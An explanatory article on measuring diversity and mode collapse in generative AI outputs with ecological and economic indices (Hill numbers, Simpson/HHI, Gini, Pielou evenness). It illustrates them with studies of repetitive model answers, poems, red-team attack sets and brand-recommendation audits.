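# Measuring diversity and mode collapse in AI outputs with diversity indices

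## From model outputs to categories, shares and distances

A diversity index is a formula that expresses how varied a set of items is as a single number. Ecologists use diversity indices to compare the plant and animal life of different sites, and economists use a closely related index to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. In recent years researchers have applied the same formulas, along with some new ones, to the poems, answers or images that a generative AI model produces when given the same request many times. Usually they want to know whether the model keeps producing the same few things. Safety testers have a similar concern that the attacks they write against a model may repeatedly probe the same weakness instead of covering many.

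### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is a model's concentration on a few kinds of output when many would be valid. The term comes from work on image generators, and "mode" is the statistical word for a peak of a probability distribution. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) proposed training two neural networks against each other, a generator that turns a random vector z into an image and a discriminator that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The paper warned of a "Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many values of z to the same image and its output is no longer diverse enough to match the training data. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to these networks, uses "mode collapse" as another name for this scenario and adds that complete collapse is rare in practice but partial collapse is common. In partial collapse, the generator makes many images with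 the same colours or textures, or several views of the same dog.

The tutorial also suggests how collapse may arise. If the discriminator adapts fully to each version of the generator, the generator does best by reproducing the full range of the data. If the generator instead adapts fully to a fixed discriminator, it does best by mapping every input z to the one image the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Ordinary training updates both at once and does not clearly favour either case. In a toy problem where the data formed several clusters, the generator produced one cluster at a time, moved to another when the discriminator learned to reject the current one, and never covered them all.

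Language models do not learn from a contest of this kind, so "mode collapse" in a language model refers mostly to the symptom. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) described the behaviour of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, and at first attributed it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The post now opens with a correction that OpenAI had apparently not used RLHF on that model. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, defined the term measurably as a large rise in the model's confidence and a fall in the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of its outputs. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), a study of repetitive machine-written stories, describes mode collapse as overfitting to a small set of samples. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026)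 concedes that the usage for language models has been "somewhat loose". Researchers first noticed the problem in language models after post-training methods such as RLHF were introduced, but it takes experiments to determine which training step causes it.

The diversity of an image generator's outputs can be compared with that of its training set, but for a request like "write a metaphor about time", nobody knows the true distribution of good answers. An index can show that a model's answers are concentrated. Calling this collapse also requires a judgement that more kinds of answer would have been valid, which the index can't provide.

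### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known recent test in *Artificial Hivemind*, which won one of four best-paper awards at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference (NeurIPS, 2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations, picked 100, and had each of more than 70 models answer each one 50 times, with settings that make responses highly random. They then used a model to convert each response into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of similar texts, and averaged the similarity over all pairs of responses that one model gave to the same query.

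The average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired responses from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth. The 50 most similar responses to a query, drawn from the combined output of 25 models, came from about eight different models on average.

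Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to using random pairs as the baseline for the 0.8 threshold, because such pairs mostly answer different prompts and so share no topic or vocabulary. Almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt would look similar beside them. They built a stricter comparison from pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the team decided that two ideas were different, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the excess is real but much smaller than the random-pair comparison suggests. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts part of this objection and calls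 the random-pair figure "not a matched baseline".

Neither team has a matched set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one for three prompts but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The comparison matters because "time is a river" is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might well overuse it too. The repetition itself seems real, because the critics measured an average within-model similarity of 0.805 on a newer group of 15 models, close to the original result.

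[Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "The repetition itself looks solid: the critics measured an average within-model similarity of 0.805 on a newer group of 15 models, close to the original result."]

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 models write 1.1 million poems. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The most frequent 1% of content words made up between 46% and 62% of all occurrences, counting a word once per poem. That share was 25% in 1,442 published human poems, but the comparison is rough because the human collection is small and includes only published work. The models also had a long tail of words and rhymes that they seldom used. Such a distribution is called skewed, meaning that a few categories hold most of the outputs and many categories hold few.

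### Two routes to a number

Suppose a model has produced N outputs. One way to proceed is to sort them into categories, groups of outputs that count as the same kind of thing. If category i holds n_i outputs, its share is

p_i = n_i / N

and the shares sum to 1. The number of categories that occur at all is the richness of the set. From here on the texts themselves drop out, and an index works only on the list of shares.

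To categorize the time metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. Of the responses from the original study, 90.2% compared time to a river, and 4.5% used the next most common metaphor, a thief. But some responses offered several metaphors, so the 2,150 responses received 3,593 labels, and only 54% of the labels were rivers. A single model that answered with long lists produced more than a third of the labels. Both percentages for the river are correct, and an evaluator has to decide whether to count responses or metaphors.

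The other route skips the categories and scores every pair of outputs for similarity, which gives a matrix with N rows and N columns. Fifty responses make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 distinct pairs. For embeddings a and b the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them,

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Matthews and Hamilton used a simpler score, the number of distinct content words that two poems share divided by the number that occur in either. On that score haiku were the most alike of the 15 poetic forms (0.159 on average) and couplets the least (0.082). Subtracting a similarity from 1 turns it into a distance, and the average over all pairs is the mean pairwise distance.

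Both methods lose information. Sorting outputs into categories ignores degrees of similarity, so a river and a stream either fall into one category or count as no more alike than a river and a thief. The result also depends on who or what does the sorting. Three clustering algorithms found 42, 5 and 4 groups in the same metaphors for time. Averaging similarity over pairs avoids sorting but hides how the outputs are distributed. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, a mean similarity of 0.8 could come from a set with one dominant metaphor and a few quite different ones, or from a set of mild rephrasings.

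### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared how different disciplines use the word "diversity" and found combinations of the same three properties:

- **Variety** is the number of categories.
- **Balance** is how evenly the items are spread over the categories.
- **Disparity** is how different the categories are from one another.

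Diversity increases when variety, balance or disparity increases and the other two stay fixed. Variety is a whole number, balance depends on the shares, and disparity depends on a matrix of distances between categories.

Two sets of 100 outputs can have the same variety and disparity but differ in balance. In an even set, ten categories hold 10 outputs each, so every share is 0.10. In a collapsed set, one of the same ten categories holds 91 outputs and the other nine hold 1 each, so one share is 0.91 and the other nine are 0.01. Variety is ten in both sets, and the disparity between categories is the same because the categories are the same. The large category is about as dominant as the river was in the original time metaphors.

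A set can also lose variety or disparity without losing the other properties. If the even set shrinks to five categories of 20 outputs each, it loses variety but stays perfectly balanced. If its ten categories change from river, thief, weaver and so on to ten kinds of flowing water, disparity falls while variety and balance stay the same. Every share is still 0.10, so any formula that uses only the shares gives the same result as before.

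Disparity is the hardest of the three to define. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, imagines three industries that each employ three occupations, with any two industries sharing exactly one. There are seven occupations in total if all three industries share the same one, and six if each pair shares a different one. Van Dam considers the seven-occupation case more diverse, even though the pairwise similarities are the same in both.

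The properties can also conflict. Stirling suggests that an energy supply with three very different sources, one of which provides 90% of the energy, might reasonably count as less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar sources. Someone else could weigh balance and disparity differently, and much of the disagreement over indices starts with such differences. Stirling doubts that any single index can combine the three properties in a uniquely robust way.

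### Why evaluators want one number

Evaluators still want a single number for the whole set, because scoring outputs one at a time does not reveal collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how, in reinforcement learning, the reward can rise and each output can score well while the outputs crowd into a small part of what the model could produce. A person reading the collapsed set one item at a time might find 100 good answers. A number for the whole set lets a developer follow a model through training or compare it with other models.

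That only works if people compute the same number. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined 188 papers that measure diversity and found about 80 measures under more than 100 names, usually with no reason given for the choice. Counting categories and averaging distances were the most common measures that fit Stirling's scheme, and measures of balance alone were nearly absent. A plain count of categories gives the even set and the collapsed set the same score.

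Red-teamers, who attack a model before release to find its weaknesses, commonly track how many attacks succeed, but the diversity of those attacks matters too. Suppose the collapsed set consists of attacks, and 91 of them are one role-play trick in different words. All 100 could succeed, and the developer would still have learned mainly about one weakness, with a single example of each of nine others. With the even set, fewer attacks might succeed but the developer might learn more. Rios-Sialer notes that uncommon patterns are often what expose security vulnerabilities, which is a reason to look beyond the most reliable attack. Diversity isn't enough by itself, though, because 100 unrelated prompts that the model handles safely are very diverse but reveal no failures.

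## The case for effective numbers of categories

A plain count of categories is easy to understand, but it is the same for the even set and the collapsed set. Some ecologists and mathematicians want to correct the count for uneven shares. They think a diversity index should give the number of equally common categories that would be as diverse as the set being measured, which they call the effective number of categories. A score of 5 then means that the set is as diverse as five equally common categories.

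In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill set out a family of effective numbers, now called Hill numbers. The fullest arguments for them are in Jost's paper *Entropy and diversity* (2006) and Leinster's mathematical book of the same title (2020). Economists call an effective number the "numbers equivalent" of an index, and political scientists use it to measure how many parties a parliament effectively has. Written English uses its 26 letters so unevenly that, by Leinster's reckoning, their effective number is about 17, the same as for 17 letters used equally often.

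### Deriving the Hill numbers

Jost starts from a premise he expects nobody to dispute, that when all categories are equally common, the diversity is the number of categories. A set with unequal shares has the same diversity as the equal set with the same value on the chosen index. To find D, the number of categories in that equal set, one writes the index for D categories with shares of 1/D, sets it equal to the unequal set's value, and solves for D.

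Many common indices depend on the shares only through the sum of p_i^q, where q is a fixed number. For D equal categories that sum is

D × (1/D)^q = D^(1 - q)

Setting it equal to the sum for the real set and solving for D gives

D_q = (sum of p_i^q)^(1/(1 - q))

This is the Hill number of order q. If an index applies a further function to the sum, that function appears on both sides of the equation and cancels, as long as it is reversible. For example, the Simpson concentration is the chance that two random outputs share a category, and the Gini-Simpson index is one minus that chance. Both give the same effective number, D_2.

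Leinster derives the formula from rarity. If a category has share p_i, its rarity is 1/p_i, and the diversity of a set is the average rarity of its outputs. In the collapsed set, 91 outputs each have a rarity of 1/0.91, or about 1.10, and each of the other nine has a rarity of 100. The result depends heavily on the type of average used. The ordinary mean is 10, because the nine rare outputs raise it, while the geometric mean is 1.65 and the harmonic mean is 1.21.

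All of these are power means. A power mean raises each value to some power t, averages the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/t. With t = 1 - q, the power mean of the rarities is

(sum of p_i × (1/p_i)^(1 - q))^(1/(1 - q)) = (sum of p_i^q)^(1/(1 - q))

which is the Hill number again. So the order q amounts to a choice of average, and a larger q brings the result closer to the rarity of the most common category. The Hill number of a set falls as q rises, unless all the shares are equal, in which case it stays the same.

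People rarely use negative orders, because the score can then exceed the number of categories. At q = -1, the collapsed set would score about 30, though it has only ten categories. When q is 0 or higher, the score always lies between 1 and the number of categories.

### Four special cases

At **q = 0**, every category that occurs contributes p_i^0 = 1 to the sum, and the exponent 1/(1 - q) is 1, so the result is the richness.

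At **q = 1** the formula breaks down, since the exponent would be 1/0, but it has a limit. Taking logarithms gives

ln D_q = ln(sum of p_i^q) / (1 - q)

The shares sum to 1, so the top and bottom of this fraction both approach zero as q approaches 1. We can therefore find the limit with L'Hôpital's rule, differentiating each with respect to q. At q = 1, the derivative of the top is the sum of p_i ln p_i and the derivative of the bottom is -1, so ln D_1 = -(sum of p_i ln p_i). This is the Shannon entropy H, the average surprise at a random output's category. Hence D_1 = exp(H), which information theorists also call the perplexity of the distribution.

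At q = 2 the exponent is -1, so D_2 is 1/(sum of p_i^2), the reciprocal of the Simpson concentration. If someone repeatedly draws random pairs of outputs with replacement, D_2 is the average number of pairs needed to get two outputs from the same category.

As **q goes to infinity**, the effective number of categories tends to 1/p_max, where p_max is the largest share, so in the limit only the share of the most common category matters. The sum equals p_max^q times a factor that stays between 1 and the richness. Raising the sum to the power 1/(1 - q) turns p_max^q into p_max^(q/(1 - q)), which tends to 1/p_max. The other factor tends to 1 because the exponent 1/(1 - q) tends to zero.

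For the even set and the collapsed set the values are:

| Order | Formula | Even set | Collapsed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | richness | 10 | 10 |
| q = 1 | exp(H) | 10 | 1.65 |
| q = 2 | 1/(sum of p_i squared) | 10 | 1.21 |
| q to infinity | 1/(largest share) | 10 | 1.10 |

At q = 1, the collapsed set has an entropy of 0.91 × 0.094 + 9 × 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.500, so its effective number of categories is exp(0.500) = 1.65. At q = 2, the squared shares sum to 0.8281 + 0.0009 = 0.829, and the effective number is 1/0.829 = 1.21. By every measure except richness, the collapsed set is less diverse than a set with two equally common categories.

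Leinster gives a real example that is even more lopsided. There are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human, so the effective number of species is 8 at q = 0 and almost exactly 1 at nearly every other order.

The logarithm of the Hill number is the Rényi entropy of order q, (1/(1 - q)) × ln(sum of p_i^q), which Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961 as a generalisation of Shannon entropy. The two always rank sets in the same order, but only the Hill number is a count of categories.

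A common unit also makes different indices comparable. Jost imagines a community with a richness of 100, a Shannon entropy of 3.91 and a Gini-Simpson index of 0.967. Those figures are hard to relate to one another, but as effective numbers they are 100, 50 and 30, and the steep drop shows that a few species dominate.

### Why entropy is not a diversity

Ecologists have used Shannon entropy as a diversity index for decades. Jost thinks highly of it but objects to treating entropy as diversity itself. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is the smallest average number of yes/no questions needed to identify the category of a random item. It is measured in bits, or in nats if the logarithms are natural, so it is not a number of categories. Jost compares the confusion to putting a sphere's radius into an engineering equation that calls for its volume.

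Doubling the number of equally common categories always adds one bit of entropy. Eight categories have an entropy of 3 bits, because three questions that each halve the field are enough to find the right one. Going from 8 to 16 categories therefore raises entropy by a third, and going from 16 to 32 raises it by only a quarter. Changing the base of the logarithm rescales every value but leaves these ratios the same. The Hill number, by contrast, doubles each time, from 8 to 16 to 32, at every order.

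Percentage changes in entropy can therefore mislead badly when there are many categories. In an example that Leinster adapts from Jost, a plague wipes out 90% of a continent's million equally common species, and the entropy falls by 17%. When a community of four equally common species loses one, its entropy falls by 21%.

In another example, an oil company plans to destroy all the wildlife on 8 of 16 islands. The islands are the same size and share no species, and each has an effective number of 4 species, so together they have 64. The plan would reduce this to 32. The company's lawyers can say that 83% of the entropy will survive, since log 32 / log 64 is 0.83, and the environmentalists' lawyers can say that the islands that will lose their wildlife hold 83% of the entropy. Both calculations are correct, even though half of the diversity will be lost. Similarly, a developer could report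 that a model kept 83% of its entropy through training when its effective number of categories had fallen from 64 to 32.

The distortion is smaller when there are few categories. The collapsed set has 22% of the even set's entropy and 16% of its effective number at q = 1, so the two percentages differ only modestly.

The Gini-Simpson index causes worse problems because it cannot exceed 1, so it barely rises once a set is fairly diverse. Jost imagines two bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and no species shared between them. The average community should have half the diversity of the two combined. Dividing the average index by the combined index gives 0.50 for richness, but 0.85 for Shannon entropy and 0.99 for Gini-Simpson, which suggests the communities are almost identical. Converting to effective numbers before dividing gives 0.50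 for all three.

He then applies this to a large survey of butterflies in the canopy and understory of a South American rainforest. Most species strongly prefer one level, where they are on average more than 30 times as common as in the other. The raw Gini-Simpson ratio is still 0.95, while the converted ratio is 0.59, close to the minimum of 0.50. Anyone who pools the outputs of two language models to measure their overlap could be misled by the raw ratio in the same way.

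The ecologist C. J. Keylock objected that the average Hill number of several communities can exceed the Hill number of the communities pooled together, which makes no sense. Suppose one model always gives the same answer and another spreads its outputs evenly over 100 different answers. Their effective numbers are 1 and 100, which average 50.5, but if each model contributes half of a pooled set, that set's effective number at q = 1 is only 20. Jost replied that one should average the entropies first and then convert the result to an effective number, much as statisticians work with variances and then take the square root. This gives an average of 10, so the pooled set is twice as diverse as the average, as it should be when the two models share no answers. This matters for evaluators because they usually have to average over many prompts.

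The argument assumes a meaning of "diverse" under which doubling the number of equally common categories doubles the diversity. Jost says this is reasonable in virtually any biological context, and it seems reasonable for kinds of attack or kinds of story as well. It is less natural in coding theory, where the number of bits is what matters and, as Leinster notes, the logarithm is more useful. Entropy and its exponential agree on which of two sets is more diverse, but the choice between them matters when someone wants to say how much more diverse one set is, or to use the value in another formula. Jost also allows the use of raw indices in applications that call for their particular properties.

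Jost's name for the converted values, "true diversities", has met with more resistance. Hoffmann and Hoffmann (2008), in *Is there a "true" diversity?*, argue that the true diversity is not what its name suggests. The word "true" does fit poorly with a family in which the collapsed set has a true diversity of 10, 1.65, 1.21 or 1.10 depending on the order. The case for effective numbers doesn't need the name, though, because Jost's examples support using a common unit.

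Language model researchers have begun to use the exponential of Shannon entropy. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) used it to measure the diversity of factual claims in models' answers, after grouping claims with the same meaning into one category. They chose it over richness because richness ignores how often each claim occurs, and over raw entropy because entropy's logarithmic scale makes meaningful comparisons difficult.

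### The objection from similar categories

The main objection to Hill numbers is that they require a list of categories and treat each category as wholly different from the others. The ten kinds of flowing water have an effective number of 10, the same as ten unrelated metaphors. Leinster, who otherwise defends Hill numbers, calls it a "glaring deficiency" that a forest of ten larch species scores the same as a forest of ten very different tree species.

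The choice of categories can greatly change the effective number. In *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security*, Hernandez-Castro and Rossman (2018) applied exp(H) to the market for desktop operating systems in June 2013, on the theory that a software monoculture is easier to attack. The effective number was 1.39 when they sorted the market into Windows (91.5%), Mac and Linux, but 3.97 when they sorted it by version, which treated Windows 7 and Windows XP as unrelated. They thought the real figure was between the two, probably nearer the lower one, because the versions share millions of lines of code. For phones and tablets, the two figures were 3.29 and 7.31.

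The same thing can happen with a model's outputs. Splitting a category never lowers a Hill number, so an evaluator who uses finer categories will tend to rate the model as more diverse on the same texts. This could easily happen with the metaphors for time, for which the clustering algorithms gave such different results.

Proponents of effective numbers accept that similarity between categories matters and have extended the formula to include it. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, complain that the usual indices rate six species of barnacle as highly as six dramatically different species. In their version, the user supplies a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of categories. The formula then replaces each category's share with the sum of all categories' shares, weighted by their similarity to that category.

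If every pair of the ten kinds of flowing water has a similarity of 0.8, the combined share for each kind is 0.10 + 9 × 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.82. The effective number at every order is then 1/0.82, or 1.22, compared with an ordinary Hill number of 10. This effective number counts categories that are equally common and completely dissimilar. When all similarities between different categories are zero, the formula gives the ordinary Hill number.

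A "species" in their formula can be any unit the user finds meaningful, and the method can also work without species. Biologists often can't say where one species of microbe ends and the next begins, but they can measure how similar two samples are, which is enough to estimate diversity. An evaluator could likewise treat every text as its own category and measure the similarities between texts. This avoids hard boundaries but requires a good measure of similarity. For the operating systems, someone would still have to decide how similar Windows 7 is to Windows XP.

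## The case for concentration and evenness indices

An evaluator checking for mode collapse may only want to know how far a few categories dominate, without needing an effective number. Economists and many ecologists measure this with an index of concentration, which rises as the largest categories take more of the total, or an index of evenness, which falls. People who prefer these indices like having a scale with fixed ends and being able to read the most common index as a probability. American regulators have also long used that index in merger policy.

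### Simpson concentration

Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, a one-page note in the journal *Nature*, considered an infinite population divided into Z groups and defined its concentration as

λ = sum of p_i^2

Each term is the chance that two independent draws both land in category i, so the sum is the chance that they share a category. Two random outputs share a category about five times in six in the collapsed set, where the sum is 0.829, and one time in ten in the even set. The index ranges from 1/Z, when all categories are equally common, to 1, when every output is in one category.

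Simpson complained that the existing measures described samples and not the population behind them. One of these was the "characteristic" that Yule had proposed in a 1944 book on literary vocabulary, so a close relative of the index was measuring repetition in texts five years earlier. Simpson's own version for samples counts pairs. N outputs form N(N - 1)/2 pairs, of which n_i(n_i - 1)/2 lie within category i, so the fraction of matching pairs is

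(sum of n_i(n_i - 1)) / (N(N - 1))

In the collapsed set this is (91 × 90)/(100 × 99) = 0.827. The nine categories with a single output contain no pairs, so they add nothing.

The index is a sum, so an evaluator can see which categories contribute to it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) uses this to study the names language models give their characters. It splits the sample index into one part from names that were already common (at least 2% of the model's baseline) and another from all other names. If a developer discourages the overused names and the model starts to overuse others, the second part rises. A check against a fixed list of banned names would not detect this change.

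### The same formula in merger policy

Economists separately developed the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is identical to Simpson concentration with firms in place of species. Adajar, Berndt and Conti (2019), in *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration*, trace it to Albert Hirschman, who used its square root to study foreign trade in 1945, and to Orris Herfindahl, who came up with it independently in a 1950 thesis on the steel industry.

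Some economists thought the squaring was arbitrary. Adajar and colleagues find the missing reason in Simpson's pairs: a question about three random draws would lead to cubes instead. The index also separates neatly into two parts. With R categories,

HHI = 1/R + sum of (p_i - 1/R)^2

The first term increases as the number of categories falls, and the second increases as their shares become more unequal. Hirschman wanted an index that responded to both. The terms are 0.100 and 0.729 for the collapsed set, and 0.100 and 0 for the even set.

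American competition authorities express shares as percentages before squaring them, so their HHI goes up to 10,000 points. On this scale, the even set scores 1,000 and the collapsed set 8,290. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm a share above 30%. The firms can try to rebut the presumption.

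The 1,800-point threshold dates from 1982. The authorities raised the threshold for the presumption to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. The Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines, as Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) notes, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still cites them as current.

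A score of 1,800 corresponds to 5.6 equal categories. That threshold reflects a judgement about competition between firms, and we have no reason to think that a set of poems becomes too concentrated at the same point. But the formula for mergers also applies to categories. Combining two firms or two categories with shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab. If an evaluator decides that "stream", with 1% of the outputs, belongs with "river", with 91%, the HHI rises by 2 × 91 × 1 = 182 points. Combining two of the 1% categories adds only 2 points. Disputes about how to sort rare outputs therefore hardly affect the index unless those outputs might belong to the dominant category.

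An evaluator needs a reference value for the same prompt instead of a legal threshold. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) calls Simpson concentration "collision probability" and subtracts the value for the population that the model should represent from the model's value. A positive difference indicates mode collapse, and a negative one means that the model's answers are more varied than the population's. If 91% of people also compared time to a river, a model's score of 0.829 would show no collapse relative to them. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) similarly measures how far the HHI of the references that language models choose exceeds a null baseline.

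Human reference values are scarce, but they are easier to collect for narrow tasks. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, 2026) compares answers from language models with those of 173 students, who wrote up to four words or images for each of five American cities and completed sentences about visits there. The researchers gathered about as many answers from the models for each combination of settings. The models' topics and associations overlapped substantially with the students', but the diversity of the two sets arose in different ways.

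### Gini-Simpson, the largest share and evenness

Many ecologists prefer the Gini-Simpson index, which is one minus the Simpson concentration, because it increases with diversity. It is 0.90 for the even set and 0.171 for the collapsed set. As the bird and butterfly examples showed, it can rise only slightly once a set is fairly diverse.

The largest share is simpler still. Economists often add up the shares of the four or eight biggest firms in a market, and the largest share counts only the biggest one. An example is the finding that 90.2% of responses compared time to a river. The largest share is easy to explain and needs little data, but it ignores how the remaining outputs are distributed.

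Evenness indices compare the shares with a perfectly equal division. Pielou (1966), in *The measurement of diversity in different types of biological collections*, is the usual reference for the evenness index that now carries the ecologist's name, which is Shannon entropy divided by its maximum for the given number of categories:

J = H / ln R

The collapsed set has H = 0.500 and R = 10, so J = 0.500/2.303 = 0.217. When all the shares are equal, J is 1.

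The Gini coefficient, which Corrado Gini introduced in 1912, is best known as a measure of income inequality and is a different thing from the Gini-Simpson index. To compute it for outputs, one lines up the categories from smallest to largest and plots the cumulative share of outputs against the cumulative share of categories. This is the Lorenz curve. If all categories are equal, it is a straight diagonal, and otherwise it sags below. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. An equivalent formula uses the differences between shares:

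G = (sum over all i and j of |p_i - p_j|) / (2R)

In the collapsed set, the large category's share differs by 0.90 from each of the other nine. Counting each pair in both directions gives a total difference of 18 × 0.90 = 16.2, so G = 16.2/20 = 0.81.

| Index | Even set | Collapsed set | Relation to Hill numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson concentration, HHI | 0.10 (1,000 points) | 0.829 (8,290 points) | 1/D_2 |
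| Gini-Simpson | 0.90 | 0.171 | 1 - 1/D_2 |
| Largest share | 0.10 | 0.91 | 1/D_q as q goes to infinity |
| Pielou evenness | 1 | 0.217 | ln D_1 / ln D_0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.81 | no single order |

Simpson concentration, the HHI and Gini-Simpson are all one-to-one transforms of the Hill number of order 2 (D_2), so they rank sets by diversity in the same order as D_2, except that Simpson concentration and the HHI fall as diversity rises. The largest share is related in the same way to the Hill number of infinite order. For anyone who only wants to rank models, the choice between these indices and the matching effective numbers affects only how the results are presented.

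Pielou evenness and the Gini coefficient describe balance but not variety. Two equal categories and a thousand equal categories both have a Gini coefficient of 0 and a Pielou evenness of 1. The two indices can disagree when the categories are unequal. Splitting each of the ten categories in the collapsed set into two equal halves leaves the Gini coefficient at 0.81 but raises Pielou evenness from 0.217 to 0.398, because the formula for Pielou evenness includes the number of categories. Pielou evenness also tends to fall when a new rare category appears.

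Economists combined the Gini coefficient with the number of firms in the Rosenbluth/Hall-Tideman index, which weights each share by its rank. The index's reciprocal equals R × (1 - G), where R is the number of categories and G is the Gini coefficient. This gives 10 × 0.19 = 1.9 equally common categories for the collapsed set and 10 for the even set.

### The Dice Roll audit of brand recommendations

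Companies increasingly want to know which brands language models recommend, but a single answer is a poor guide because the next one may differ. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) proposes sending the same prompt many times, extracting the brand names from each answer with a list of aliases, and computing indices from the counts. Żatuchin recommends using at least two models from different providers, a temperature of 0.3 (which allows only limited randomness), and a pilot of ten runs to work out how many runs are needed.

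The protocol specifies one index of how stable the counts are, either the Gini coefficient or the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It also specifies the similarity between embeddings of the answers, and a Gini coefficient for how unequally brands share the recommendations across prompts. Pielou evenness, which is Shannon entropy divided by its maximum, is optional. Żatuchin would include it only if a pilot shows that it behaves differently from the Gini coefficient.

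The reason for leaving it out is a rank correlation of -0.99 between the two, with a 95% interval from -1.00 to -0.91. The correlation is based on 150 answers about Valentine's gifts, from three models that each answered five prompts ten times. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten of the 15 combinations of prompt and model involve two models that named almost no brands, and the software mostly matched fragments of words. Of its 117 matches in those answers, 100 were "away" and "ember", and 89 were inside longer words. Żatuchin says the correlations describe only this table of matches.

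The paper separately reports any measure that needs brand-by-brand data, so the Gini coefficient and entropy in this comparison appear to describe how evenly the number of brands was spread over the ten answers. They don't seem to measure how evenly the mentions were spread over the brands, which is the kind of evenness relevant to mode collapse.

The paper also describes an earlier analysis of gift recommendations, in which prompts about women produced fewer brands than prompts about men but distributed them slightly more evenly. The reported figures, apparently ratios of women to men, are 0.464 for the number of brands and 1.010 for evenness. The system would therefore look roughly fair by the Gini coefficient alone but severely biased by brand count alone.

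In the Valentine's data, Google's Gemini named slightly more brands per answer for women than for men (12.9 against 11.3), though chance could explain the difference. Even when such a difference is real, the Gini coefficient can miss it. A model that recommends five brands equally often to women and ten equally often to men has a Gini coefficient of 0 for both.

The Gini coefficient also depends on how the data are pooled. In a study of 250 questions about brands in various industries, Gemini had the lowest coefficient of three models (0.198) when Żatuchin added up all brand mentions, but the highest (0.691) when he computed each brand's share within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. The exact values deserve little weight, because the 1,267 "brands" came from a search for capitalised words and the corrected version of the paper didn't recompute them. But an auditor who reports a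 Gini coefficient has to say how they calculated the shares.

All five datasets in the paper come from Żatuchin's earlier studies, and he runs a company that sells a product based on the protocol. He also tested the statistical method for choosing the number of runs on three datasets from other teams, and its predictions mostly held, but none of those datasets concerned brands.

### The number of categories, and dominance

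Critics object that these indices hide how many categories there are. Pielou evenness and the Gini coefficient do so by design. The HHI depends on the number of categories, but only slightly when one category is large. If the nine outlying outputs in the collapsed set all belonged to a single category instead of nine, the number of categories would fall from ten to two, but the HHI would rise by less than 1%, from 8,290 points to 8,362 (0.91^2 + 0.09^2 = 0.836).

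In *The Anatomy of Concentration*, Ahern, Kong and Yan (2024) show that the choice of order can reverse a conclusion. They measured how employment was divided among firms with at least 20 employees in the average American industry. The effective number of firms at order 2, which is the reciprocal of the HHI, fell from 46.8 in 1990 to about 30 in 2020. This agrees with the widespread view that American industries have become more concentrated. At order 1, however, it rose from 649.9 to 693.2 over the same period, which suggests a slight fall in concentration. Ahern and colleagues conclude that the HHI overweights evenness and underweights the number of firms.

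The choice of index doesn't always matter much. Adajar and colleagues found that the HHI and several other concentration indices followed very similar trends when the drug Lipitor lost its American patent protection and generic competitors entered the market.

Defenders of the HHI can reply that a test for mode collapse is supposed to detect when one answer dominates. If 91 of 100 answers are the same, a user who asks twice will usually get the same answer both times, whether the other nine are all different or all alike. A large change in an index between those two cases would reflect a difference that few users would notice.

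In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 difficult graph problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, so an accuracy score would not show how little the solutions varied. In 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem, both answers used the same kind of solution, compared with about 19% if the model had spread its answers uniformly across the kinds.

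A plain count also exposed this collapse, since the eight answers contained an average of only 1.16 distinct solutions. Rare solutions have few chances to appear in eight attempts. But a large sample can contain many rare categories while one still dominates, as in the collapsed set, and then the HHI detects the concentration that the count misses.

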